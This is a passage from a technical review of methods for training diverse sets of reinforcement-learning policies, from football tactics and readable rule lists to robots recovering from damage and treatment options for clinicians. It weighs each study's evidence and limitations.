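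The argument assumes that the distance measure is a true distance, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct path, and that every round finds the best allowed policy. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the kernel version, which doesn't use a true distance. Another theorem shows that, under continuity assumptions, SIPO settles at a point where small adjustments no longer help, a weaker guarantee than finding the best policy.

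In practice, the sequential method may even do better, because each round is an easier problem. Ten policies trained together have 45 pairs to keep different, while a sequential round never has more than nine. One test used a simple navigation task in which an agent could go to any of several landmarks. With four landmarks, four policies trained together reached 2.0 different ones on average, and four trained in sequence reached 3.5. With five landmarks and five policies, the averages were 2.2 and 4.5. Sequential training takes longer, though, because the rounds cannot run in parallel. Chen and colleagues reported that training policies together saved a lot of time, but their method shares one network between the policies, so the two results don't directly conflict.

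### How many ways to score a goal?

The main evidence for recognisable strategies comes from three football tasks. In one, three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper. The others are a counter-attack and a corner kick, in which the method controls all eleven players. The table shows the average number of different strategies found, over three runs:

| Task | Policies trained | SIPO, kernel | SIPO, Wasserstein | Best other diversity method | New random seeds |
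|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Counter-attack | 4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Corner | 4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 against 1 | 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.7 | not reported |

With four policies in the smallest task, SIPO barely beats training the same algorithm four times with new random seeds. Fu and colleagues call random seeds a strong baseline there and note that no method can score above four. SIPO has a clearer lead in the eleven-player tasks. With ten policies, it finds 5.7 strategies, compared with 3.7 for the best of the other methods reported. That comparison leaves out random seeds, which came close to SIPO with four policies, so it is unknown how much of the gain with ten policies comes from SIPO.

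A computer program counted the strategies. At each moment of a winning attack, it recorded which attacker was nearest the ball, ignoring moments when nobody was close, and then removed consecutive repeats. This left a passing route such as 1–2–1, in which player 1 passes to player 2 and gets the ball back. Two policies counted as different if their routes differed.

The researchers adopted this rule after a more general measure, state entropy, failed to capture differences in passing that a football fan would notice first. State entropy estimates how widely a population's states are spread. In the counter-attack, one SIPO population contained four different passing strategies and scored 0.0378. Four policies trained with new random seeds all kept passing to the same player, yet they scored slightly higher, at 0.0397, apparently because they shot from different places.

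Passing routes are much closer to what a spectator sees, but they don't correspond one-to-one with named tactics. Fu and colleagues describe seven policies from one run of the 3-against-1 task. In the first, all three attackers join in, which distracts the defender. The second and sixth are "pass-and-shoot", and the third and seventh are "one-two" moves, in which a player passes, runs past the defender and receives the ball back. So policies that the program can count as different may share a name. The one-two is probably the most persuasive example of a recognisable strategy, because human teams use it very often. SIPO found it in every run, and the other methods never did.

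The researchers chose these names themselves, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test with other viewers. A simple test would be to show people pairs of clips and ask whether the two teams use the same tactic. If their answers matched the passing routes, the claim that the strategies are human-interpretable would be much stronger.

Two further experiments support measuring distance between states rather than actions. When the researchers used an action measure instead, the number of strategies fell only from 3.0 to 2.7 in the 3-against-1 task, but from 3.0 to 1.7 for corners. In the kernel version, they also added the players' actions to the state. This made no difference in the 3-against-1 task, but the number fell from 3.3 to 2.3 in the counter-attack and from 2.7 to 1.0 for corners. These results are consistent with idle players creating false variety, since teams of eleven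 have more of them.

### Different, but how good?

Some of the strategies rarely win. The four policies from the Wasserstein version won 48%, 44%, 55% and 17% of counter-attacks, and 78%, 57%, 56% and 31% of corners, with large differences between runs. The kernel version did better in the counter-attack, where its policies won 70% of the time on average and used more passing routes than policies trained with new random seeds, which won 50%.

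In a task where a simulated human body has to walk, training for variety reduced returns. Ordinary training had an average return of 5,299, while SIPO's two versions averaged 3,763 and 3,508, about 29% and 34% less. The Wasserstein version scored 0.71 for how much its policies differed in the forces at their joints, compared with 0.53 for the best other method. Fu and colleagues also tried DOMiNO on this task, and it scored only 0.01. That is hard to reconcile with the variety Zahavy and colleagues reported from their own walkers. The new implementation or the choice of features may partly explain the discrepancy.

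The strongest evidence for SIPO on both counts comes from a small StarCraft battle in which two marines have to beat one stronger enemy that can only attack at close range. SIPO's policies won almost every time, and maps of the marines' positions show that the fights happened in visibly different areas. The other methods won just as often but visited a slightly narrower range of states.

All these experiments measure variety under the same conditions as training, so they do not show whether a team that has learned the one-two copes better with an unfamiliar defender.

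### Different rules for the same behaviour

SIPO's policies are neural networks, so a person can recognise what they do but cannot read them. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, work from the other end and evolve a population of readable policies. Each policy is a list of rules that the agent tries in order until one applies. For cart pole, a single rule earned the maximum return of 500:

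```
if angle > -0.02 and angular velocity > -0.30:  push right
else:                                           push left
```

The search keeps a MAP-Elites-style archive with one policy per cell. It scores each policy by its average return minus a penalty for every condition in its rules, so when returns are equal, the policy with fewer conditions scores higher. The two descriptors that define the cells are the number of rules and the average size of their thresholds. Shahnazari and colleagues say that the second captures differences in behaviour, but both are calculated from the policy's text, not from what the agent does.

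One of their own examples shows how little such descriptors may have to do with behaviour. The best policy they print for MountainCar has five rules, where p is the car's position and v its velocity:

```
if v > 0.00:                                  push right
else if p > 0.30 and p < 0.60 and v > -0.07:  push left
else if p > 0.30:                             push right
else if p < 0.60:                             push left
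else if v > -0.03:                            push right
else:                                         push left
```

If the car is rolling right, the first rule applies. Otherwise the car is at rest or rolling left, and the remaining rules nearly always push left. The third could apply only if the car were rolling left at top speed high on the right-hand hill, where it has had no room to pick up speed. The fifth would need a position of 0.60 or more, but the episode ends at the flag, at 0.50. In practice, the whole list amounts to the familiar trick of pushing right if v is above zero and left otherwise.

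The archive would file that one-line version under one rule and the longer list under five. They look like different strategies on the page, but someone watching them act could not tell them apart. Readable policies still have an advantage here, because a person can find the redundancy by hand, which would be hopeless with two neural networks.

Shahnazari and colleagues report no figures for the variety in their archives and no test with human readers. They credit Ferigo and colleagues with an earlier use of MAP-Elites to evolve decision trees. A search could combine readable rules with descriptors of behaviour, such as how many times the car swings back and forth before it reaches the flag. The resulting archive could offer policies that a person can both read and tell apart by watching.

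### Asking people to name what they see

If the aim is variety that people recognise, a more direct approach is to ask them. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) have a person watch short segments of behaviour during training. The person labels each one with a type, such as "running" or "jumping", or marks it as irrelevant. Their method, SRSD, works as follows:

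1. Train a set of skills to explore and to differ from one another, without any labels.
2. Show segments to a person and collect labels.
3. Train a small network to predict the label from the states and actions.
4. Assign every skill to one of the relevant types, with equal numbers for each.
5. Continue training, with an extra reward when the network recognises a skill as its assigned type. Return to step 2 until the budget of labels runs out.

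The extra reward is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right type. It is about −0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and −2.3 if it is 0.1. The weight on this reward grows as more labels are collected. Assigning the types in advance stops all the skills from drifting towards whichever behaviour is easiest to learn.

In earlier methods, people chose which of two segments they preferred. This works less well when there are many types of behaviour. Learning about jumping, for example, requires a person to judge which of two segments shows the better jump, but with 16 types, most pairs contain no jump. Hussonnois and colleagues prove that the chance of a useful answer shrinks in proportion to the number of types, but not when people give labels instead. In a navigation task where the types were different sectors of a room, the preference-based method began to miss sectors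 once there were four, while SRSD covered up to 16 fairly evenly.

The method also has to choose its segments carefully. When it picked them at random, only 2% of the labels for a simulated hopping robot were relevant. Using the prediction network to help pick them raised the share of relevant labels above half for every robot.

In the main experiments, however, a program generated the labels from the reward functions of known tasks. The only human labellers were the researchers. They gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes for the navigation task with four sectors, and the resulting skills looked much like those learned from the program's labels. Their answers disagreed with the program's 30% of the time, which is a lot when labellers only have to say which part of a room a path leads to. Each label took roughly three seconds because each segment was a still picture of a path. Labelling videos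 of a robot would take longer, and people who had not designed the task might disagree more.

### Letting a language model describe the difference

Some researchers replace the person with a model trained on large amounts of text or images. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang and Moerland (2025) use such a model to score states by how well they match a person's intentions, and adjust the diversity reward by that score. In their example, a simulated cheetah had learned to roll in every direction, which earns a high diversity score but is not what anyone wanted. With the adjusted reward, it learned to avoid rolling and flipping. This removes unwanted behaviour, but doesn't by itself ensure that the remaining skills look different from one another.

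Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, use a language model to measure the difference itself. A program first turns the state into a plain sentence. GPT-4 then describes the state according to the user's prompt, and another network converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = 1 − cos θ

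where θ is the angle between their vectors. Identical descriptions have a distance of zero, however much the states differ in other ways.

This is useful for a robot arm that has to move a cube. Methods that reward any difference can teach the arm to wave about in the air, as *Trajectory First* also found. Rho and colleagues prompted the model to describe only the gap between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and after that only how far the cube had moved. Waving at a constant distance from the cube doesn't change the description, so it earns no reward. Their skills moved the cube half a metre on average, five times as far as those of the next best method.

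The distance has a mathematical flaw, because a detour can be shorter than the direct path. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, each of the two steps measures 0.29, but the direct distance from first to last is 1. The researchers avoid this problem by applying the measure only to consecutive states, and they prove that this is enough to define a consistent distance between all states.

They judged the results by how far the cube moved, how much of the table it covered and how useful the skills were for later tasks. These are good measures of whether the robot does something with the cube, but they don't show whether people see the same differences that the language model describes. The user's prompt also has much the same role as a behaviour descriptor, since someone must already know that the cube matters and the arm's posture doesn't, although it is easier to write that in a sentence than as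 a formula.

### Learning a descriptor from judgements of similarity

People can often say which things are alike without being able to say why. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses such judgements to learn behaviour descriptors. In its method, DivHF, a person sees three runs of a policy and picks the two that are most similar and the two that are most different. DivHF then trains a network to give each run a few numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers, and MAP-Elites uses those numbers as its descriptors.

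Wang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking robots with 25,000 sets of three. A program, not people, answered every question by comparing how long each foot touched the ground. This tests whether the method can recover a descriptor the researchers already know, but not whether people's judgements would be consistent enough to learn from. At ten seconds per question, one person would need about 69 hours to answer all 25,000. The researchers acknowledge the number of questions as a limitation.

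Even with perfectly consistent answers, the results were mixed. The table shows how often the learned numbers ranked all three pairs in a new set correctly. Three pairs can be ordered in six ways, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Robot | Descriptor learned without feedback | DivHF |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 56% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 66% |
| Ant | 37% | 72% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% |

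Feedback clearly helps, though only slightly for Humanoid. With the true foot-contact descriptor instead, the archives scored on average about two and a half times as high for combined quality and variety.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They ask whether the second or the third item is more like the first, and they collect new judgements as the search goes on. The first policies in a search are mostly bad, so a descriptor learned from them may not suit the better ones that come later. For a simulated robot arm, the search reached 77% of the possible positions, compared with 80% using the true descriptor and 63% for the best method without feedback. A program again gave the answers, both for the arm and for a robot in a maze.

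Ding and colleagues did use human judgement for a third task, generating images from text. They learned the descriptor from a model of how people compare images, then ran a blind study with 50 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants found the method's images more varied than ordinary ones in 67% of cases and less varied in 25%. They preferred the method's images in 58% of cases and the ordinary ones in 32%.

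This is good evidence that descriptors based on human judgement can produce variety that strangers notice, but the strangers were looking at pictures, and a person can compare two pictures of a bear at a glance. Comparing two policies means watching at least one episode of each, and policies that look alike from one starting position may behave quite differently from another.

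## Does a set of policies cope better with damage and changed surroundings?

A set of policies copes better than a single policy if at least one member still works after damage or a change in surroundings, and the agent can find that member in the few trials it has.

Suppose each of five policies has a 30% chance of still working after a change. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they all succeed or fail together, as five nearly identical gaits would, the chance is still 30%.

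The robot must also find a gait that still works, which is harder in a large set. If 1% of 13,000 gaits still work, the set contains 130 good ones, but a robot that tries gaits at random has only about an 8% chance of finding one in eight trials.

### A robot that loses a leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) damaged a six-legged robot in several ways and measured how quickly it found a new way to walk. They first used the archive method MAP-Elites to build a map of gaits in simulation. The six behaviour descriptors were the fractions of time each leg touches the ground, with five possible values each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits. Each gait is a fixed rhythm set by 36 numbers, so it is a very simple policy that doesn't react to what the robot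 senses.

The speeds in the simulation serve as the robot's first expectations. When its performance drops, it tests the gait with the highest expected speed and measures how fast it really moves, using a camera. It then corrects its expectations for similar gaits too. After one test, of a gait χ, the expected speed of any gait x is approximately

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, χ) · (measured speed of χ − P(χ))

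where P is the speed in simulation, and k is a measure of similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the descriptors of the two gaits get further apart. After several tests, a statistical model called a Gaussian process combines all the corrections. It also gives each gait an uncertainty σ(x), which is lower near gaits the robot has tested. The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05σ(x). It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still expects from any gait.

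For example, suppose there are three gaits. In gait B, one leg's share of time on the ground differs by 0.25 from gait A, and in gait C it differs by 1. The robot expects A to be the fastest, at 0.40 metres per second, but measures only 0.10. With the researchers' settings, the expectations change as follows:

| Gait | Expected speed before the test | Expected speed after testing A |
|---|---|---|
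| A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The robot skips B and tries C. If C moves at 0.27, the search ends after two trials. One bad result can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits, so a robot can search thousands of them in a few minutes.

Cully and colleagues ran the physical robot 40 times in each of six conditions. The table compares its median speed, in metres per second, with that of a standard hand-designed gait:

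| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The median recovery took 8 trials and 66 seconds when one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, or when two legs were missing. Nine in ten of these runs needed between 3 and 16 trials. Across all six conditions, 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule.

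The hand-designed gait cannot adapt at all, so beating it is a low bar. A better test compared the full method with versions that lacked some of its parts, on a simulated robot that had lost one leg. These are the median speeds:

| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map, with gaits picked at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map, with the statistical model but no expectations from simulation | 0.20 | 0.25 |
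| Map, with policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No map, with the statistical model | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No map, with policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even random picks from the map reached about 80% of the full method's speed, so many of the gaits must still have worked with a leg missing. The map therefore contributed most of the gain, and the guided search added the rest.

The methods without a map had to learn to walk from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how well a robot could do by adjusting one good gait. It also doesn't include a map of thousands of good gaits that are all alike. Zahavy and colleagues later ran a control of that kind with their simulated walkers, and found that ten policies trained without a reward for differing from each other did no better than one.

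The map also helped on slopes, although the researchers had built it on flat ground. On slopes of up to 10 degrees, the simulated robot with a missing leg found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15 trials. On steeper slopes, it was slower and needed more trials.

### When the right movement is missing

In a second experiment, a robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin after one of 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees. The arm reached the bin in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two.

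Cully and colleagues explain that the movements needed after these two kinds of damage were not in the map. The descriptors recorded where the gripper ended up but not how the arm bent to get there. For each position of the gripper, the map kept only the posture with the most evenly bent joints and discarded other postures that might have worked after the damage, so no method of searching the map could find them.

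A later method, reset-free trial and error, builds the same kind of map and relies on some of the intact robot's good policies also working on the damaged one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), this assumption holds mainly for complex robots, such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A robot with few joints may have no other way to move once one breaks.

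### Rewarding difference only in good policies

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, built the case for diverse sets into a training method called SMERL. Like DIAYN, it trains one network for all the policies, with an input z that selects one of them. The reward at each step is

r + α · [log q(z|s) − log p(z)] if the policy's return is at least R* − ε, and r otherwise

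where r is the task's own reward and R* is the best return from ordinary training. The part in brackets is DIAYN's reward for visiting states that reveal which policy is acting. In the robot experiments, α was 10 and ε was 10% of R*. If the best return is 900, a policy that earns 850 gets the bonus and one that earns 800 does not.

Kumar and colleagues also define the changes that a complete set of such policies would cover. A changed environment is covered if its best policy meets two requirements:

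- In the original environment, its return is within ε of the best.
- It leads the agent through the same states and actions in both environments.

An obstacle in the centre of the 5-by-5 grid meets both conditions. The route along the top edge is still open, was already one of the best, and still passes through the same cells. Weakening all of a robot's motors probably does not meet both, because every policy then moves the robot's body differently.

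The proof assumes that the set has at least as many policies as there are deterministic near-optimal policies. On the grid, that means at least 65,536 policies, although the two edge routes are enough to handle any single obstacle. The theorem therefore gives little indication of how well a small set will do, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how many policies different situations need.

The researchers tested sets of five policies on three simulated robots: a cheetah, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. After training, they added an obstacle, pushed a joint for five time steps, or switched off some motors for up to 100 steps. They ran each policy for one trial episode, then evaluated the best one over five more.

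SMERL matched or beat SAC, a standard algorithm, whether SAC had trained one policy or five. RARL, which trains a single policy while an adversary pushes the robot, handled pushes and failed motors better than a single SAC policy did, but handled obstacles worse because its adversary could not create them. SMERL was the most consistent method, but not always the best. Adding DIAYN's reward to the task reward regardless of the return worked better than SMERL for the walker with failed motors. After the largest changes, every method failed on most tasks.

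The returns of the individual policies show when having a choice helped. These come from one SMERL training run with the cheetah, and values closer to zero are better:

| Strength of push | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

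Policy 3 was the worst before the change and by far the best at a strength of 500. A developer who kept only the policy with the highest return would have discarded it. At 900, none of the policies did well. Policy 5 was the best without an obstacle and at every obstacle height, so having the other four added nothing in those tests.

The researchers chose α and ε by testing SMERL on one of the changed tasks, the cheetah with a low obstacle. They tuned the rival methods in the same way, so this doesn't obviously favour SMERL. But a developer who cannot foresee the change can't run such a test, and the results were sensitive to ε.

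### What randomness in a single policy can cover

SAC is a maximum-entropy method, which means that it rewards a policy for acting unpredictably as well as for doing the task. It maximises the expected sum of

r + α · H

where H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, a measure of how random the choice is. A random policy can take many different routes, so it has some of the variety of a set.

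In the 5-by-5 grid, all the routes are equally long, so a randomly placed obstacle stops a mixture of routes as often as a single one. Randomness helps when the obstacle is in the worst place for the policy. A policy with a fixed route fails every time if the obstacle is on that route, while a policy that flips a coin to choose between the two edge routes fails half the time. No mixture does better in the worst case, because every route passes through one of the two cells next to the start. An agent that keeps the two routes as separate policies and switches after a failure fails only once.

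Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a general result about the worst case. An adversary may change how the environment responds to actions, within a budget. For an episode of T steps, they show that

worst-case objective ≥ T · exp(J)

where J is the maximum-entropy objective in the unchanged environment. Training that raises J therefore also raises a floor under the worst case. The worst-case objective here still includes the entropy bonus, but a corollary gives a similar bound for reward alone.

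The catch is that J must use a different reward from the one the developer cares about:

r̄ = (1/T) · log r + (entropy of the next state)

The logarithm makes training favour steady rewards over variable ones with the same average. A constant reward of 0.5 and a reward that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average, but their average logarithms are −0.69 and −1.20. The formula requires positive rewards, and its second term requires knowledge of how random the environment is, unless that randomness is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy training is not robust for the reward it trains on.

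The adversary can use its budget to make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. When the agent has a fixed list of actions, the budget is at least the policy's entropy summed over the episode, so a more random policy is safe against more changes.

One of their examples gives a sense of scale. An agent moves along a line from −10 to 10, and the adversary makes its movements noisier and shifts each one by β. The guarantee covers this if

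½β² + c ≤ budget per step

where c is a constant of about 5. Even an agent that picks its action completely at random between −10 and 10 has an entropy of only about 3. The policy's randomness alone is therefore not enough to guarantee cover for any shift in this example.

In experiments, maximum-entropy policies coped with moderate changes. In one task, a simulated robot had to put a peg in a hole, and a search program looked for the most harmful place to move the hole. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. When the researchers changed the masses in other tasks, policies trained with a large entropy bonus did about as well as two methods designed for robustness, or better. When a puck was knocked aside while the robot was pushing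 it, only the policy trained with the largest bonus coped with the bigger knocks.

Conversely, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of reward functions, there is a reward for which maximum-entropy training produces the policy with the best worst-case performance across that collection. But that reward is the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities, so computing it requires finding the policy first.

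SMERL trains with SAC, and its advantage over plain SAC suggests that choosing between distinct policies has a benefit beyond that of randomness alone. The comparison doesn't quite test the theorem, however, because Kumar and colleagues made every policy take its average action during evaluation, which removes the randomness that the theorem depends on. They report that this made no method worse.

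### Varying the training, or learning after the change

Instead of training a diverse set of policies, developers can train one policy under varied conditions or let the agent keep learning after deployment.

Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, give the usual case against varied training. Developers must foresee the variations, the task becomes harder to learn, and the policy may do worse in normal conditions. This drop in performance can be large, as it was for the robot arm that Dai and colleagues trained on random colours. But if the developer has foreseen the change, a policy trained for it may need no failed trials to find out what works.

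RARL's results fit this pattern, since training against pushes helped with pushes but not with obstacles. But RARL trains against the most damaging pushes its adversary can find, not a broad random mixture. None of the main comparisons by Cully, Kumar or Chalumeau and their colleagues includes a policy trained on randomly varied damage, obstacles or gravity. These comparisons show that a diverse set of policies can help when the training conditions were not varied, but not that it works better than varied training.

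The evidence on continued learning is more direct. Derek and Isola (2021), in *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, trained agents to find food on a grid from chickens and towers. Their method, ADAP, gives the network three extra numbers that determine which policy it follows, and rewards policies for choosing different actions in the same state. After a change, a search tries out different values of the three numbers and leaves the network as it is. The researchers compared this with further training of an ordinary network. The table gives the agents' lifetimes in time steps:

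| Change | Ordinary network, no further training | Ordinary network, 2,000 more episodes | ADAP, 200 episodes of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall between agents and food | 40 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Food only in a far corner | 60 | 60 | 74 |
| Plentiful food that returns slowly | 28.5 | 55.2 | 158 |

ADAP did better with a tenth of the episodes. This may be because it already had policies that tended to walk in various directions. In the first two rows, the ordinary network didn't improve at all, because its agents never reached the food and so had nothing to learn from. ADAP's gains in those two cases are modest, though, and 2,000 episodes is a short training run.

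ADAP failed when chickens became poisonous. Derek and Isola suggest that a policy that ignored half of the food would have earned too little reward in training to be included in the set. They then trained a new set under a rule that an agent that had fed from either chickens or towers could no longer feed from the other. This rule rewarded specialists, and the new set included policies that attacked only towers, which coped well with the poison. A method that keeps only near-optimal policies can have the same problem, because the policy needed after a change may perform poorly before it.

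Variety also didn't help when food became so meagre that agents had to harvest it very quickly. The ordinary network did best, perhaps because this task was the most similar to training and its training had not traded performance for variety.

A diverse set can also be the starting point for further learning. Chalumeau and colleagues trained a new network to steer a simulated cheetah over hurdles by choosing from a set of existing policies every ten steps. Only two of the eight methods they compared had produced policies that the network could combine into repeated jumps. Training the network also took 200 million time steps, far more than a damaged robot could manage.

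*Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Anakewat, Osa and Harada, 2026) applies the idea to recorded data that mixes successful and failed attempts. The method extracts a varied set of skills, giving more weight to the successful parts of the recordings, and a second network then learns online which skill to use. The method learned simulated maze and kitchen tasks faster than existing methods. This suggests that variety can speed up later learning, although learning a new task is not the same as recovering from damage.

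### Does a larger set help?

Chalumeau and colleagues compared eight ways of producing diverse policies, including SMERL and several archive methods, each with an archive of up to 1,024 policies. After training the policies on simulated robots, they changed gravity or the strength of one leg's motors. For changes of less than 50%, archive methods that use gradients did about as well as methods that reward a policy for being identifiable, such as SMERL and DIAYN. In the most extreme conditions, an archive method was best in 10 of 12 cases. At a quarter of normal gravity, the archive method PGA-ME lost at most 40% of its performance, while the methods that reward identifiability lost at least 60%.

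The researchers call this "few-shot" adaptation because it involves no retraining, but selecting a policy took many trials. They ran every policy 100 times in the changed environment and picked the one with the best median. A full archive would need 102,400 episodes, which would take more than nine days at eight seconds each, the time Cully's robot needed for a trial. The results show that a large set often contains a policy that still works, but not that a robot could find it in time.

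A larger set can also be less robust than a smaller one. In *Generalizing Diversity with the Signature Transform*, Feiden, Paparella and Garcke (2024) trained three sets of policies for cart pole and tested them in 400 versions of the task with different gravity and pole length. They counted only each set's best policy in each version. The first set was an archive that used the final position of the cart and the angle of the pole as descriptors. The second was an archive that used a 155-number summary of the whole episode. The third consisted of 48 policies from four ordinary algorithms, with no reward for difference.

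| Set | Policies | Policies that were best somewhere | Average return of the best policy (maximum 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | 612 | 34 | 146.6 |
| Whole episode | 127 | 20 | 255.5 |
| Ordinary algorithms | 48 | 16 | 253.6 |

The set with 612 policies was by far the least robust, and most of its policies contributed nothing. The choice of descriptors mattered here, but it mattered less for the six-legged robot, where Cully and colleagues got similar results even with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63.

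The 48 ordinary policies did as well as the better archive. Feiden and colleagues suggest that gradient-based training may produce more robust policies than random variation does. The use of four algorithms may also have provided some variety. They describe their results as anecdotal, and cart pole is a very easy task. Still, a developer who wants a robust set should compare it with a few dozen ordinary training runs before adopting a special method.

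### Physical robots since 2025

Most of these experiments took place in simulation, where a fall can't damage a robot. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents URSA, a method that a four-legged Unitree A1 robot used to learn a varied set of gaits directly in the real world. The robot practises partly in a learned model of its own movements, which reduces the number of real trials, and the training also takes safety into account. After damage, the robot reuses selected gaits from the set. URSA beat the methods it was compared with in 5 of 9 kinds of simulated damage and 3 of 5 kinds of real damage. This is useful evidence from a physical robot, but URSA had no advantage in the other six cases.

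*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) reports that a physical four-legged robot could carry out a varied set of skills learned in simulation. The skills therefore still worked after at least one change of conditions, the move from simulator to hardware. Losing a leg is a much larger change, and Cully's robot is still the most thorough test of it among these studies.

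## Where does a range of strategies serve people better than one best policy?

A damaged robot needs a different gait when its usual one no longer works. People can also want a choice of strategies when nothing has broken. Doctors may care about side effects that the reward doesn't measure, and an agent in a shared kitchen has to work with people who do things differently from one another. Whether extra strategies help depends on who or what chooses among them and what information that person or program has.

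### Four treatments of nearly equal value

Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, propose showing doctors several good treatment policies instead of one. For example, if several small doses of a drug work about as well as one large dose, the better choice may depend on whether the patient will remember to take them all. A policy trained to maximise survival won't necessarily account for this.

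Their method trains policies one after another. Each new policy maximises

return + α · D

where D is its difference from the most similar existing policy and α sets how much that difference counts. To compute D, the method compares whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. It uses a similarity k, which is 1 for identical trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones:

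D = (average k within policy A) + (average k within policy B) − 2 · (average k between A and B)

If each policy only ever produces one trajectory, the first two averages are 1. D is then 0 when the two trajectories are identical and nearly 2 when they have nothing in common.

The researchers could not test policies on patients, so they used records of 9,860 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Every half hour, the policy chooses one of six levels of fluid and one of six levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). In this version, training rewards a policy for giving high probability to the treatments in the records. Two policies count as different if they give different probabilities to the same recorded stays.

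The four resulting policies had an estimated value of about 9.33 on new records, compared with 9.29 for the doctors' own decisions. For one patient, the first policy nearly always chose a low dose of vasopressors with a medium amount of fluid, while two others put more weight on medium and high doses. The near-equal values are not very surprising, since all four policies partly copy the same doctors. Judging by these estimates from existing records, the policies are about as good as current practice, but they could still be far from the best achievable.

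Masood and Doshi-Velez intended the policies for review by clinicians but did not test them with any clinicians. Reviewing them could be a lot of work. If each policy independently has a 2% chance of a dangerous fault that testing missed, the chance that at least one of four has such a fault is about 8%.

### A choice at every decision

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a set-valued policy, which lists one or more acceptable actions for each state. The doctor or patient picks an action at each step rather than choosing between whole plans. Research of this kind usually uses survival as the reward because it is easy to measure. A doctor choosing from the list can also consider side effects, cost, the available equipment or the patient's preferences. Adding these to the reward instead would require fixing in advance, for every patient, how much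 survival a given side effect is worth.

Small losses add up over repeated decisions. Suppose a patient needs ten treatment decisions. The best treatment always keeps the patient alive, and a gentler one has a 96% chance of doing so each time. If the policy allows any action within 5% of the best, assuming the best treatment is used at every later step, it will list the gentler treatment at all ten steps. If a doctor picks it every time, the patient's chance of survival falls to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

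Tang and colleagues therefore value each state by the worst choice the doctor could make from the list, now and later:

V^π(s) = min Q^π(s,a), over the actions a on the list for state s

They require this value to be at least (1 − ζ) times the best possible, where ζ is the allowed loss. In the example, with ζ = 0.05, the gentler treatment is on the list for the last decision because 0.96 is above 0.95. One step earlier, choosing it could lead to a value of 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92, so the policy leaves it out there and at every earlier step. This keeps the patient's chance of survival at 96% or higher, but gives the doctor a choice only at the last decision.

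This worst-case rule partly addresses the worry about how much there is to check. The records in the medical experiment cover up to 72 hours, with a decision every four hours. If nine of those 18 decisions offered two options each, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible courses of treatment, and a single bound would cover them all. However, the proof that such a policy exists requires that rewards are never negative and that a patient never returns to an earlier state, and the medical task meets neither condition.

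That task was to choose treatments for sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs, using the records of 20,940 patients. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one suggested treatment. Two estimation methods put the value of a policy that spreads 99% of its choices over the suggested treatments at about 3% and 8% below that of the best policy. These estimates do not measure what a doctor would achieve by choosing among the suggested treatments for good reasons.

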